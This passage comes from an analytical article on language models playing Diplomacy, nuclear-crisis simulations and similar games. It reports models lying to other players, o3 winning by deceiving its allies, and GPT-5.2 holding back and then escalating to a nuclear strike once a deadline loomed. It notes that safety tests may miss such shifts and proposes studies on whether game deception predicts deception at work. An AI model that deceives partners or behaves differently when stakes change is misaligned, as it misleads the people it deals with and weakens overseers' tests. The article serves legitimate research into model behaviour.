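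That skill has improved quickly. Blanco reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is rated 580 Elo points above GPT-5.4 from March, enough to win 97% of games between them. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost equally good at lying. Astra's lead over Anthropic's models comes mainly from playing the good team, where OpenAI's models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence.

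GPT-6 Astra was reportedly also the strongest player in the September 2026 Diplomacy chart, so its strength may carry over between the two games. The chart's claim that Claude lied most is also compatible with Patel's results, because two models can be equally good at lying but lie at different rates.

Other results show that a model's ranking in one game does not always carry over to another. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games in a Werewolf benchmark by the startup Foaster.ai, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Diplomacy, GPT-5 played poorly until it received more aggressive instructions. In *The Better Angels of Our Machines*, an informal tournament covering 17 games, nine different models became champions, though luck may explain some of that variety.

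### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Payne's crises also resemble Diplomacy in that players can say one thing and do another. Two models lead rival nuclear powers, and on each turn both announce what they intend to do and privately choose what they will actually do, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. But with only two players, there are no coalitions, and nobody else can punish a broken promise.

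Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, including one each against a copy of itself. In the other 18, the results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

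The samples are small. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, a split this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time, and the same is true for Claude. Payne also acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At the middle level, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This differs greatly from the pacifism that Every reported in Claude Opus 4, a model of the same generation.

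GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear strike on the last turn. The strike matched what it announced that turn, and an accident built into the simulation then enlarged it into all-out war. Payne describes the strike as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but the game is clearer evidence of a sudden change of behaviour than of planned deception.

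The change resembles GPT-5's improvement in Diplomacy under aggressive instructions. In both cases, an OpenAI model that had seemed passive attacked capably once the situation required it. A safety test using only the calm version would have missed this.

Payne also sees striking parallels with the repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the study that 404 Media covered, which used earlier models from the same companies. In those games, Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were cooperative and Claude was flexible. This is the best evidence so far that models from one developer keep a recognisable style across games. But the style did not predict success, since Gemini came first in that study's final contest and last in the nuclear crises. The pattern also does not fit o3, an OpenAI model that won at Diplomacy by deceiving its allies. A developer's name is not a reliable guide to how a model will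 behave, since the rate of deception among OpenAI's three models in Four Bridges ranged from 6% to 90%.

Some of the models' habits may be specific to one game. In the nuclear crises, none of them ever used any of the eight options for making concessions. In Diplomacy, however, Kimi K2 gave up a home centre and later its last fleet at its enemy's request.

### What would a direct test look like?

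The closest thing to a direct test uses simpler games than Diplomacy. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared models' behaviour in games from behavioural economics with their performance in teams doing scientific work. As the title states, behaviour in the games predicted team performance. According to the paper, earlier studies had not tested for such a link.

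This result is encouraging for the use of games in general, but the study measured how well scientific teams performed, and members of such teams share a goal. It does not show whether a model that betrays its allies in Diplomacy would also mislead a business partner.

Researchers could test whether behaviour in Diplomacy predicts behaviour outside it by having the same versions of many models play the game and also do realistic work for clients with competing interests. For example, agents for several companies could negotiate over deliveries from a shared warehouse, with reasons both to help each other and to break their agreements. In both settings, software would record each promise and whether the agent kept it. Replaying the situation from the moment of the promise would help separate lies from changes of plan.

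The study would need about 30 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 between the two settings, and more if many of them come from the same few developers and behave alike. It would also have to account for general ability, because a weak model may break promises in both settings by losing track of them. It should include an ordinary single-model honesty test as well, because the extra cost of running long games would be hard to justify if Diplomacy predicted conduct at work no better than that test did.

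A smaller experiment could isolate the effect of knowing that a situation is a game. Researchers could keep the payoffs of Four Bridges but replace the rooms with four computer servers, one of which is about to fail. Each agent would need a server to finish a job for its client, and only one agent would know about the fault. If models warned each other about the server but not about the death room, the game setting would probably explain much of their deception in the original version. If they concealed the fault as often as they concealed the death room, it would be harder to dismiss their behaviour in games as play.
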